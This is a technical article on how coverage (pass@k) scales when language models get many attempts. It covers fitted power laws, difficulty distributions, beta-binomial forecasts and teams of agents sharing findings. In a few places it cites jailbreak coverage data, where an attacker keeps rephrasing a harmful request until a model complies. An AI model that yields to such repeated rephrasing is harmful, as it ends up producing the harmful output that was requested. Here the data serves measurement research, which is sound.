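In the first version of their paper, Brown and colleagues reported that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH was 82.9% at N = 100 and 98.44% at N = 10,000. Each of the three formulas has two free parameters, so these two points determine it.

For the exponentiated power law, take −log(coverage) at both points. It is 0.1875 at N = 100 and 0.0157 at N = 10,000, a fall by a factor of 11.9 over a hundredfold increase in N. The exponent is therefore

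b = −log(11.9)/log(100) ≈ −0.54

Going back from N = 100 to N = 1 is another factor of 100, so −log(coverage) at one sample is 0.1875 × 11.9, or about 2.24. This gives a = −2.24 and a single-sample coverage of e^(−2.24), or 11%.

The log-linear curve gains 7.8 points per tenfold increase. In the miss-rate power law, α is 0.52. The measured values at N = 1 and N = 10 are the ones Iyengar calculated from the released samples:

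| N | Measured | Log-linear | Exponentiated power law | Miss-rate power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 67% | 11% | −87% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 52% | 43% |
| 100 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 1,000 | | 90.7% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 98.44% |
| 100,000 | | 106% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

None of the fitted curves matches coverage at small N. The log-linear curve is far too high there and passes 100% at about 16,000 samples. The two power laws are almost identical from N = 1,000 upwards, but at N = 1, one is 16 percentage points too low and the other gives an impossible negative value.

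The exponentiated power law does better when judged only by its overall fit. A curve that passes through the measured values at N = 1 and N = 10,000 gives 65% at N = 10 and 87% at N = 100, each about 4 points too high. The fit would look good on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. But an exponentiated power law has a constant exponent, and the exponent of the measured curve changes from about −0.42 over the first 100 samples to about −0.54 between 100 and 10,000.

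The exponent is also sensitive to small changes in the data. In the December 2024 revision of the paper, the same two coverage figures are 79.8% and 95.3%, which changes b from −0.54 to −0.34 and the implied single-sample coverage from 11% to 35%. At N = 10,000, six of the 128 problems are unsolved in the revision instead of two. This lowers coverage by only 3 points but triples the miss rate, which determines the exponent when coverage is high. The log-linear curve still passes 100% before N = 100,000.

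Brown and colleagues fitted their curves by least squares on coverage itself, using about 40 values of N spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This uses far more of the curve than a fit through two points does. However, it gives a one-point error the same weight at 98% coverage as at 50%, even though one point is half of the miss rate at 98% and only a fiftieth of it at 50%. Such a fit can follow the visible curve closely and still badly misestimate how many problems remain unsolved when coverage is high.

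### Where the formulas fit poorly

Brown and colleagues say their fits are less exact than scaling laws for training. The clearest failure is on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct departs visibly from the exponentiated power law. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that they limited each proof to 200 tokens, so a theorem with no proof that short would remain unsolved at every N. If there were several such theorems, coverage would level off below 100%, which this formula does not allow.

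A more general problem is that the fitted curves can be wrong at small N. Doubling the number of samples can at most double coverage, because the chance of success in 2N attempts cannot exceed the chance in the first N plus the chance in the second N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, published fitted values of a and b for seven Pythia models on MATH. All seven curves rise by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2 between N = 1 and N = 2, so none can be correct over that range. For Pythia-160M, the formula gives coverage of 0.14% at N = 1, half of what Brown and colleagues measured, and 61% at N = 10,000, much closer to the measured 57%.

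*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains how small-N data can also give the wrong exponent. A miss rate may be the sum of two power laws, one large but falling quickly and the other small but falling slowly. Suppose it is 0.9 N^(−0.8) + 0.05 N^(−0.1). It falls from 95% at N = 1 to 18% at N = 10, and a single power law through those points gives 0.13% at N = 10,000. The actual value is 2%, nearly all from the slow term, which had little effect on the drop from N = 1 to N = 10.

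Some coverage curves do not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined data on jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps rephrasing a harmful request until a model complies. Coverage here is the share of requests that eventually succeed. The exponentiated power law fit coverage well for several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, −log(coverage) fell faster than any power law, because every request succeeded within the sampling budget. Whether a power law appears depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains, as the next section explains.

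### Similar curves within a model family

Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have similar S-shaped curves on a given task, at different positions along the logarithmic N axis. To check this, they shifted each curve left until it started at the coverage the family's best model reaches with one sample. The shifted curves nearly overlapped.

Shifting a curve along a logarithmic axis multiplies N by a constant. If the curves are shifted copies of one another, a weaker model needs more samples to reach 10% coverage, but every model in the family needs the same multiple of that number to reach 50%. In the exponentiated power law, replacing N by sN turns a N^b into (a s^b) N^b, so a pure shift changes a but not b.

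However, Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted exponents do change, increasing in magnitude with each larger Pythia model, from −0.194 for the smallest to −0.370 for the largest. According to these fits, raising coverage from 10% to 50% takes 73 times as many samples for Pythia-160M (from about 43 to 3,100) and 26 times as many for Pythia-12B (from about 5 to 123). If the fits can be trusted, the resemblance is therefore only approximate.

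The fitted exponents may not be fully reliable. If the models shared one curve that was not an exact exponentiated power law, fits over the same range of N would still give different exponents, because a stronger model would be further along the curve. The curve in the Llama example above steepened in this way as N grew. Overlaying the curves, as Brown and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it does not assume a formula.

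### What a counted success means

A final answer can be correct even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Brown and colleagues therefore checked by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, three per problem. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them, including all 30 for problems that the model solved more than 75% of the time and 11 of the 15 for problems it solved at most 10% of the time.

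Three of the other four came from a problem with a mistake in the answer key. The problem asks for a gambler's average loss over three races, which is $3.50, but the answer key lists $3. The smaller Llama model was marked correct whenever it wrongly answered $3. The larger one never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only GSM8K problem it was marked as failing.

The check is reassuring about a fairly capable model on easy problems, although the hardest group contained only five problems. The evidence is less reassuring for weak models on MATH. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested how many of the same 128 MATH problems could be solved without reading them. For every problem, they submitted the same list of the most common answers in the benchmark's training set. The first 1,000 answers covered 73% of the problems, more than any Pythia model covered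 with 1,000 samples. They also read ten of Pythia-12B's correct answers and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% coverage with 1,000 samples, much better than guessing. But ten of its samples followed by 990 answers from the list reached 91%, so most of the gain over pure guessing came from the first ten samples. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because the list never repeats an answer and a model often does. It also depends on the answers being short and drawn from a small set, so submitting the same 1,000 proofs for every theorem in a set could not reach 73% coverage.

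Guessing matters most at large N. If a model cannot solve a problem but guesses the right number once in 1,000 attempts on average, the problem has a 63% chance of counting as solved at N = 1,000 and is almost certain to count at N = 10,000. The top of a coverage curve, where the exponent is most sensitive, may therefore partly measure how easy the last few answers are to guess. For code, the equivalent risk is a faulty test suite, which a later section covers.

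One remedy is to count a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines such a measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), using the same subset estimator with c replaced by the number of samples that pass both tests. Reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical, so a language model judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited the measure by planting errors separately in the reasoning and in the final answers. Two of the judges rejected a solution much more often when its final answer was wrong, but approval rose again when the same wrong answer ran consistently through the reasoning. These judges mostly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and did not reliably detect the errors planted in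 the reasoning.

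## Why average coverage follows a power law when single problems do not

On a single problem, every extra sample multiplies the miss rate by 1 − p, so the miss rate (1 − p)^N falls exponentially. A benchmark's miss rate is the average of these single-problem miss rates, but at large N it often falls more slowly, as a power law, so each halving takes more samples than the one before.

Schaeffer and colleagues posed this puzzle and found that, for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, the curve for each problem fell exponentially while the average followed a power law. They found the same pattern in repeated attempts to elicit harmful output. But the single-problem curves are weaker evidence than they look. The only data the subset estimator uses is c, the number of correct samples, and when N is well below M its miss rate is close to e^(−cN/M). It would therefore give nearly exponential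 curves even if the attempts were correlated. The near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick measured between attempts is better evidence.

Average coverage can follow a power law, even though coverage on single problems does not, because problems differ in difficulty. If p is the chance that one sample solves a problem, N samples will almost certainly solve it when p is far above 1/N and almost certainly fail when p is far below 1/N. The miss rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N. If each tenfold cut in that threshold leaves the same fraction of those problems below it, the miss rate follows a power law in N.

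In a hypothetical benchmark, half of the problems have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. The benchmark's miss rate is 65% at N = 10, 33% at N = 100, 16% at N = 1,000 and 8% at N = 10,000. It roughly halves with each tenfold increase in N, even though each group's miss rate falls exponentially. By N = 1,000, nearly all the remaining misses come from problems harder than those in the two easiest groups.

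### From the difficulty distribution to the exponent

Real difficulty distributions are smoother than this. Let f(p) be the density of p over the problems, so that the share of problems between two values of p is the area under f between them. The average miss rate is then

miss rate = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, integrated from p = 0 to p = 1

Suppose that the density f(p) is close to K p^(α−1) near p = 0, where K and α are positive constants. If α = 1, the density is flat near zero. If α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so the benchmark has many very hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues show that α is the exponent of the miss-rate power law.

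Pick a small cutoff, say p = 0.01. Problems above it contribute at most 0.99^N to the miss rate, which eventually becomes smaller than any power of N. So only the density near zero matters at large N, and there K p^(α−1) can replace f(p). For small p, (1 − p)^N is also close to e^(−Np). The integral becomes

∫ K p^(α−1) e^(−Np) dp

Now substitute u = Np, so that p = u/N and dp = du/N. Every N comes out of the integral:

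miss rate ≈ K N^(−α) ∫ u^(α−1) e^(−u) du = K Γ(α) N^(−α)

The remaining integral, from zero to infinity, does not depend on N. It is the gamma function, Γ(α), which equals 1 at α = 1 and about 1.77 at α = 0.5. The constant A in the previous section's miss-rate power law is therefore K Γ(α).

The simplest case is a benchmark whose values of p are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The integral is then exactly 1/(N + 1), which is 9.1% at N = 10. If every problem instead has p = 0.5, the miss rate at N = 10 is 0.5^10, or 0.1%. Both benchmarks have an average success rate of 50%. The table adds two more with the same average:

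| N | Every p = 0.5 | Uniform from 0.1 to 0.9 | Uniform from 0 to 1 (α = 1) | Density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

A power law requires problems with p arbitrarily close to 0, not just a wide spread of difficulty. The benchmark with p between 0.1 and 0.9 has a wide spread, but its miss rate soon falls exponentially because no problem has p below 0.1.

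As explained in the previous section, halving the miss rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples. When α = 1, that means doubling N. In the last column, where α = 1/2, it means quadrupling N, so the miss rate falls from 5.6% at N = 100 to 2.8% at N = 400 and 1.4% at N = 1,600.

### What a power law implies about the problems

Conversely, if the miss rate approaches A N^(−α), the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(α)) p^(α−1). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this assuming that no problem has p exactly zero and that the density is continuous near zero, without wild oscillations. If the density does oscillate, Karamata's Tauberian theorem still shows that the share of problems with p below a small value x is about A x^α/Γ(α + 1). So a true power law is possible only if the benchmark has a tail of ever harder problems.

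No benchmark has such a tail, because every benchmark has a finite number of problems. Once N is far above 1/p for the hardest problem, the miss rate falls exponentially. On 128 problems, a power law can therefore describe only the middle of the curve, before the hardest few problems account for most of the misses.

The theorem also applies only when coverage is close to one. Pythia-160M reached 57% coverage on MATH after 10,000 samples, so nearly all of its curve lies outside the theorem's range. An exponentiated power law fits that part of the curve well, but this is an empirical result that the theorem doesn't explain.

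As a check, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates of the Pythia models on individual problems. They had to cap the distribution well below 1, because for most models the highest success rate was around 0.01 or 0.1. The exponent this distribution implied was close to the one fitted to the coverage curve. But both exponents come from the same counts of correct samples, so the agreement mostly shows that the chosen family of distributions describes those counts well.

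Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks have so many hard problems. Designers may choose problems with a spread of difficulty so that a benchmark is neither trivial nor hopeless, and researchers may pay more attention to benchmarks that give neat power laws. Both conjectures are plausible, but neither predicts a particular exponent, so there is no obvious reason to expect the exponent from one benchmark to hold on another.

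### Why the average success rate overstates coverage

By Jensen's inequality, the average of (1 − p)^N over problems is at least (1 − s)^N, where s is the average of p. Average coverage is therefore at most 1 − (1 − s)^N, with equality only when every problem is equally hard. Bay and Yearick add that the gap between coverage and this bound can only widen if problems become more unequal in difficulty while s stays the same.

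In Iyengar's example from the first section, where s was 27%, this upper limit is 96% at N = 10, but the measured coverage was 61%. An average of 27% is compatible with any coverage from 27% to 96% at N = 10. Coverage stays at 27% if the model always solves 27% of the problems and never solves the rest, because extra samples don't help.

Knowing both the average success rate and the spread across problems helps a lot in predicting coverage at small N. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Bay and Yearick measured an average single-attempt success rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same randomly chosen problem. These two numbers determine a beta distribution for a problem's success rate p, with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where α is 0.29 and β is 0.79. The distribution gives a coverage of 59% at N = 10, close to the measured 61%.

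At N = 10,000, the same distribution gives a miss rate of 5.5%, or about seven of the 128 problems, but the model missed only two. The average and the spread depend mostly on problems that the model solves fairly often, whereas the miss rate at N = 10,000 depends on problems with p near 1/10,000. Two distributions can therefore have the same average and spread but very different miss rates at N = 10,000.

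### Problems that more samples never solve

Everything so far assumes that every problem has some chance of success. If a share z of the problems has p = 0, the miss rate levels off at z as N grows, and coverage approaches 1 − z.

When p is exactly zero, the cause is usually the setup, such as a wrong answer key, a tight length limit or a sampler that discards unlikely tokens. In practice the difference between zero and nearly zero hardly matters, because a problem with p of one in a trillion will almost certainly stay unsolved at any practical N.

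A power law can fit the data closely even when such a plateau lies at larger N. Suppose that 2% of problems are impossible and the others contribute 0.8 N^(−0.5) to the miss rate. The total is 27.3% at N = 10 and 10% at N = 100. Between those two points, a pure power law through them stays within about 0.3 percentage points of the true curve, a difference far too small to detect on a typical benchmark. But at N = 1,000,000 it predicts a miss rate of 0.2%, while the true rate is 2.1%. The impossible problems account for half of the misses only when N reaches 1,600.

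The unsolved problems also can't tell us whether coverage will plateau. A problem with p of one in a million has a 99% chance of yielding no correct answer in 10,000 attempts, which would make it look the same as an impossible problem. Levi's 2024 formula allows for a plateau through its ceiling parameter, the share of problems with p above zero. But a fit can't determine this parameter if the data end before the curve starts to flatten.

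### Memorisation and correlated attempts

Levi derived the same power law from a different assumption, that a system has memorised every answer perfectly but sometimes fails to retrieve one. The chance of failure varies between items according to a beta distribution. The probability of failing all N attempts, averaged over items, then follows a power law at large N. Its exponent is the parameter that controls how many items are almost impossible to retrieve.

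The mathematics requires only a beta distribution of difficulty and independent attempts, not the interpretation in terms of memory, so this is a special case of the result above with a ceiling added. Levi also points out that the average miss rate is a Laplace transform of the difficulty distribution. In principle, one could therefore invert a coverage curve to recover that distribution. This would be hard in practice because very different distributions can produce nearly identical curves over a limited range of N.

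Levi's second formula is a real rival, because it explains the slow rise in coverage without any differences in difficulty. Every problem has the same p, but attempts become less and less independent, so that N attempts are worth only

1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/N^κ

independent ones, where κ sets how quickly later attempts lose their value. At κ = 1 this sum grows like the logarithm of N, and the miss rate becomes an exact power law at large N. With κ below 1 the miss rate eventually falls faster than any power law, and with κ above 1 it levels off.

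The counts for individual problems are evidence against this account. If all problems had the same p and attempts were only weakly correlated, each problem would have about the same share of correct samples. The counts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH are far more uneven than that. Strong correlation could produce uneven counts in a single run, but then a problem's success rate should change from one session to the next, contrary to what Bay and Yearick found.

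### How training changes the tail

Because p depends on the model as well as the problem, training can change the difficulty distribution, which has been held fixed so far. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, works out this change in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A linear predictor learns from examples with noisy answers, some much noisier than others. At test time the prediction stays fixed, and each attempt draws a new noisy answer. The attempt succeeds if that answer falls within a set distance of the prediction.

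This reverses the usual setup, in which the model's answers vary and the correct answer is fixed. Levi argues that the reversal affects only the constants, not the exponent, if the allowed distance is small and the distributions are smooth.

In this model, an example can be hard because its answers are so noisy that few land near any prediction, or because the prediction is far from the average answer. Training can fix only the second problem. Each cause produces its own power-law tail of hard examples, and the tail with the smaller exponent dominates at large N. The exponent due to prediction error is inversely proportional to the predictor's average squared error, so it rises during training. The observed exponent rises with it until it reaches the value set by the noise. After that, further training still lowers the miss rate by a constant factor but no longer makes the curve steeper.

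This means computation is better spent on training while the exponent is still rising, and on more attempts once it has levelled off. Levi found the predicted behaviour in simulations. Similar behaviour appeared on images that human labellers disagreed about and in a small experiment with school mathematics.

Planning a language model's training this way would be premature. The theoretical model assumes a perfect verifier, a linear predictor, and noise unrelated to an example's other features. Its formula for how quickly training reduces the error also assumes a noise exponent above 2, whereas the exponents fitted to language models are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Either those language models are still far from the point where training stops helping, or the formula doesn't apply to them.

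There is some evidence from real models that the general direction is right. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured coverage on 128 GSM8K problems for Pythia models of different sizes, at several stages of training. For each N they fitted

−log(coverage) = E + B × (pretraining compute)^(−g)

where E, B and g are constants that depend on N. The exponent g rose from about 0.12 at N = 1 to about 0.33 at large N, so coverage improved faster with pretraining when the models had more attempts. That is the same interaction that the linear model predicts, seen from the other side. If pretraining makes the miss rate fall faster with N, then a larger N must make it fall faster with pretraining. The fits don't show whether the exponent eventually levels off, which is the more distinctive prediction.

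The constant E, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the irreducible error, fell from about 2 at N = 1 to roughly zero by N = 100. The name is misleading. If an error of 2 were irreducible, no amount of pretraining could raise single-sample accuracy above e^(−2), or 13.5%, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 77% of GSM8K attempts. The term probably reflects the weakness of the Pythia models or their training data rather than a limit of the task.

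Schaeffer and colleagues used these fits to forecast −log(coverage) for the largest Pythia model. To get within about 10% at N = 1 or N = 100, they needed data from models trained with at least a hundredth as much compute. At N = 10,000 they needed models closer to the target in compute, and the relative errors were larger. This is consistent with the theory, because coverage at large N depends on the few hardest problems, and smaller models give little information about those.

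### Agents that share what they find

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies only when attempts can't influence one another. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested what happens when they can. Their main experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, in which an agent must work out the rules by playing. They gave teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents a shared directory for posting findings and compared each team with the same number of isolated agents. Every agent had the same move limit.

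| | Games solved, averaged over 25 games | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 isolated agents | 1.4% | |
| Team of 3 | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 isolated agents | 2.2% | |
| Team of 5 | 8.0% | 33 |

It therefore took at least four times as many independent agents to match a team. On one game, LP85, none of 64 solo runs succeeded, but teams of five won 65% of the time. Communicating made teams use nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of isolated agents, but isolated agents would have needed about four to five times a team's tokens to match its success rate.

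The exact multipliers are uncertain. The published rates for individual games imply that only eight of the 1,600 solo runs succeeded, six on one game and one each on two others. The figure of 33 depends heavily on those two single successes. If each of those games had been won twice, about 21 independent agents would have matched the team of five. The evidence for a large benefit is stronger than the evidence for any particular number, and comes mostly from LP85 and from the game FT09, where the success rate of five agents rose from 40% to 100%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve these games easily, so the comparison shows the value of sharing, not the limits of current AI.

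A simple model helps explain the benefit. Suppose a task has ten stages, each taking an agent a random amount of time that averages one hour, and the agents have five hours. A lone agent has about a 3% chance of finishing in time, and the chance that at least one of five isolated agents finishes is 15%. If all five can move on as soon as any of them completes a stage, the team finishes more than 99.9% of the time. The team does better because it needs only one quick member at each stage, whereas an isolated agent has to get through all ten stages quickly on its own.

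The example depends on agents being able to recognise progress. In ARC-AGI-3, the game signals when they complete a level. Park and colleagues found a similar advantage in two tasks with numerical scores. In one, agents had to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four isolated agents reached 3,160. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents working on methods for training language models, with an automatic test suite scoring every saved model. From the 21st hour on, every new best model either merged the work of several agents or was trained from such a merge.

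Teams can lose their advantage when they get no reliable feedback during a task. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official grader runs only after the agents finish. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.4% for two independent attempts. With only two team runs, the comparison shows no clear difference, but it fits the simple model, in which teams have no advantage on single-stage tasks.

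Sharing can also reduce the variety of attempts. If five agents all adopt the same approach, their coverage may be no higher than that of one or two independent attempts. Small budgets are another problem, because agents spend effort coordinating before they find anything worth sharing. When Park and colleagues split one agent's budget of moves among a team of five, the team did worse than the single agent on both games they tested.

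## Forecasting coverage beyond the samples that were drawn

The subset estimator only works up to N = M, so any coverage figure for a larger N is a forecast. Measuring coverage at N = 1,000 on 128 problems takes 128,000 samples, while a forecast from 16 samples per problem takes 2,048. However, the forecast requires an assumption, either about how the curve continues or about how hard the unsolved problems are.

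### Extending a straight line

Under an exponentiated power law, log(−log(coverage)) is linear in log N. An experimenter can therefore estimate coverage at every N up to M, take the logarithms, fit a line by least squares and extend it to predict coverage at a larger N.

Kazdan and colleagues raise four objections to regressions of this kind. The data points are not independent, because they all come from the same counts. Their variances also differ greatly. For the problem with p = 0.01 and 200 samples discussed earlier, the standard error was 0.7 percentage points at N = 1 and 30 percentage points at N = 100, yet least squares gives both data points the same weight. The curve may not follow a power law. If it does, the term that matters at large N may be too small to detect at small N, as in the earlier example of a miss rate made of two power laws.

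The last two objections are the serious ones because a wrong formula biases the forecast, and adding more problems won't correct that. Dependence and unequal variances make the fit noisier than necessary and its error bars wrong, without biasing the forecast.

Kazdan and colleagues report that regression forecasts were poor and often exceeded 100%, so they had to cap them there. The regression in their paper models −log(coverage) as a linear function of log N, which makes coverage a power law in N that grows without limit. An exponentiated power law, which cannot exceed 100%, instead makes log(−log(coverage)) linear in log N.

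The difference is large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where coverage is 27% at N = 1 and 61% at N = 10. The single-logarithm line through those two points reaches 100% at about N = 40. The exponentiated power law through the same points gives 83% at N = 100 and about 93% at N = 1,000. Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% at N = 100, and Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculated 93.3% at N = 1,000 from the released samples. This is only one curve, and its two starting values were estimated from 10,000 samples per problem, so the match doesn't show how well the method works with noisy estimates. It does suggest that the regression Kazdan and colleagues tested was a weak baseline.

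### Fitting the difficulty distribution

The alternative is to estimate how p is distributed over the problems and calculate coverage from that. Levi's 2024 formula already assumed a beta distribution of difficulty, but Levi fitted it to the coverage curve. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the results on individual problems. A problem with p well below 1/M usually has no successes, so its p can't be measured, but the experimenter can still count the problems with no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore divide the range of p into bins, the lowest running from 0 to 1/M, and count the problems whose measured rate c/M falls in each. They then fit a beta or similar distribution, capped at some maximum p, by choosing the parameters that make those counts most likely.

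The paper claims that fitting the distribution takes far less computation than regression, based on a test with synthetic data that had a known power law. Each method estimated the exponent from a subset of the problems and samples. The distribution fit had about a tenth of regression's relative error, and regression needed about 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to match it. The saving therefore applies to estimating an exponent when a power law is known to hold. Coverage at a given N also depends on the constant in front of the power law, and real benchmarks may not follow a power law.

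Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned fit is biased. When they simulated 10,000 problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 100 samples each, the fitted distribution put far too much weight near zero. They attribute this to the choice of bins. The method also treats the measured rate c/M as if it were p. A problem with p = 0.02 has no successes in 100 samples 13% of the time, and it is then counted as having p below 0.01. The formula for estimating the cap is also weak, because it is modelled on one for uniform distributions and has no justification for other shapes.

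Their replacement drops the bins and works with the counts directly. Suppose that p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that c is binomial given p. Averaging the binomial probability over p gives the likelihood of seeing c successes in M samples:

P(c) = C(M, c) × B(c + α, M − c + β) / B(α, β)

Here B(x, y) is the beta function, the integral of p^(x−1) (1 − p)^(y−1) from 0 to 1. The method multiplies these likelihoods over all the problems and picks the α and β that make the product largest. M may differ from problem to problem. The forecast is then

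miss rate at N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

The first factor is the chance that one attempt fails. The second is the chance that another attempt fails given that the first did, and it is larger because a problem is more likely to be hard if an attempt at it has failed. With α = β = 1, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × N/(N + 1), or 1/(N + 1), which is the result for evenly spread p. At large N the forecast always becomes a power law with exponent α, which follows from the choice of a beta distribution rather than from the data.

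The fitted α matters most for problems with no successes. If all 100 attempts at a problem have failed and β = 1, the chance that the next 1,000 also fail is 9% when α = 1 and 49% when α = 0.3. The problem's own record is the same in both cases, so its forecast depends on the α estimated from the other problems.

### Extra attempts at the hardest problems

At large N an easy problem contributes almost nothing to the miss rate, whether its p is 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan and colleagues therefore spend a fixed total of samples unevenly, by repeating these steps:

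1. Find the smallest number of successes that any problem has so far.
2. Among the problems with that number, keep those with the fewest attempts.
3. Pick one of them at random, draw one sample and record the result.

After the last sample, they fit the beta-binomial model to the counts. The likelihood stays valid because each choice of what to sample depends only on results already seen. The subset estimator becomes biased because sampling of a problem stops just after a success, and the usual regression needs the same M for every problem.

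Until every problem has a success, the rule cycles through the unsolved ones. Suppose 95 of 100 problems have p = 0.3 and the other five are very hard. The easy ones take about 3.3 attempts each, or 317 in all. With a total of 10,000 samples, the five hard ones get about 1,900 attempts each, compared with 100 under even sampling. The share of problems solved by then comes close to measuring coverage at N = 1,900 directly, without a forecast. If half of the problems are hard instead, each hard one gets only about 200 attempts. This fits simulations by Kazdan and colleagues, in which uneven sampling helped most when a few problems were very hard and hardly at all when most problems were hard.

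Their theoretical argument supports a slightly different rule. For a simple estimator that substitutes c/M into the coverage formula, they show that the best number of attempts is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2N−1)). This is largest at p = 1/(2N) and zero for impossible problems. The actual rule can't identify impossible problems, so it keeps sampling them, which still provides some information. In a simulation with half of the problems at p = 0.3 and half at p = 0, sampling all problems equally left the model unable to tell impossible problems from hard ones, and its coverage forecasts stayed too high for longer.

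In another simulation they drew p evenly between 0 and 1 for 64 problems, allowed 256 samples in total and forecast coverage at N = 1,000. The typical error, taken as the square root of the mean squared error, was:

| | Even sampling | Extra samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

An even spread is itself a beta distribution, so the beta-binomial model was exactly right here, which real benchmarks do not offer.

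The tests on real data used the released samples for MATH and CodeContests, and jailbreaking attempts on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Each benchmark had between 100 and 200 problems, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem. In the main comparison, every method got 10,000 samples in total, an average of at most about 100 per problem. Kazdan and colleagues compared each method's forecasts with the coverage calculated from all the recorded attempts. For N from 10 to 1,000, the beta-binomial fit with uneven sampling was the most accurate across the models and benchmarks. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The binned fit consistently underestimated coverage at large N.

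These results favour the combined method, but they don't show how much each part contributes. The rival methods used even sampling, so they had to extrapolate to values of N that uneven sampling may have reached directly. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not isolate the benefit of the sampling rule on their real data. They also point out that 10,000 attempts are too few to measure a p much below 1/10,000, and that developers may want forecasts several orders of magnitude further out.

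Even with unlimited samples, the method can forecast coverage incorrectly. The fit converges to the beta distribution closest to the benchmark's actual difficulties, but its coverage can differ from the benchmark's.

### Mixtures and other priors for small budgets

A single beta distribution can take only a limited range of shapes, so Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a weighted sum of up to four. They forecast the miss rate by combining the components' individual forecasts with the same weights. They choose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters.

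They tested the method on 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts at every task. Eighty combinations came from four mathematics competitions with 30 tasks each, and twenty from five newer competitions with 30 to 53 tasks. The other four used 3,600 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. For each combination they kept M attempts per task, forecast coverage at N = 60 and compared it with the subset estimate from all 80. The baseline was the shortcut of putting c/M into the coverage formula. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

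| M | Older competitions: shortcut | Older competitions: mixture | Newer competitions: shortcut | Newer competitions: mixture | SuperGPQA: shortcut | SuperGPQA: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

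The mixture is much better when attempts are scarce, but its advantage on competition problems disappears by M = 40 to 60. At M = 60, the subset estimator beats both methods on all three collections, with errors of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 points. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the subset estimator whenever M is at least N. The shortcut is an easy baseline to beat because it is known to underestimate coverage. The reference also includes the M attempts each method used, which makes errors look smaller as M approaches 80.

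The criterion chose a single component in 95% of all fits, so the test mostly evaluated the plain beta-binomial model rather than a mixture. Every SuperGPQA fit at M = 5 had a single component, so the mixture does not explain the small errors there. One likely reason is the large number of tasks, which lets the fit estimate α and β precisely.

The method also gives confidence intervals. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals for coverage at N = 60 were 25 points wide on average, and all 20 contained the reference value. This is a lenient check, because the intervals account for variation in which tasks are chosen, while the reference value was computed on the same tasks. For one model on SuperGPQA, the intervals were 2.7 points wide on average.

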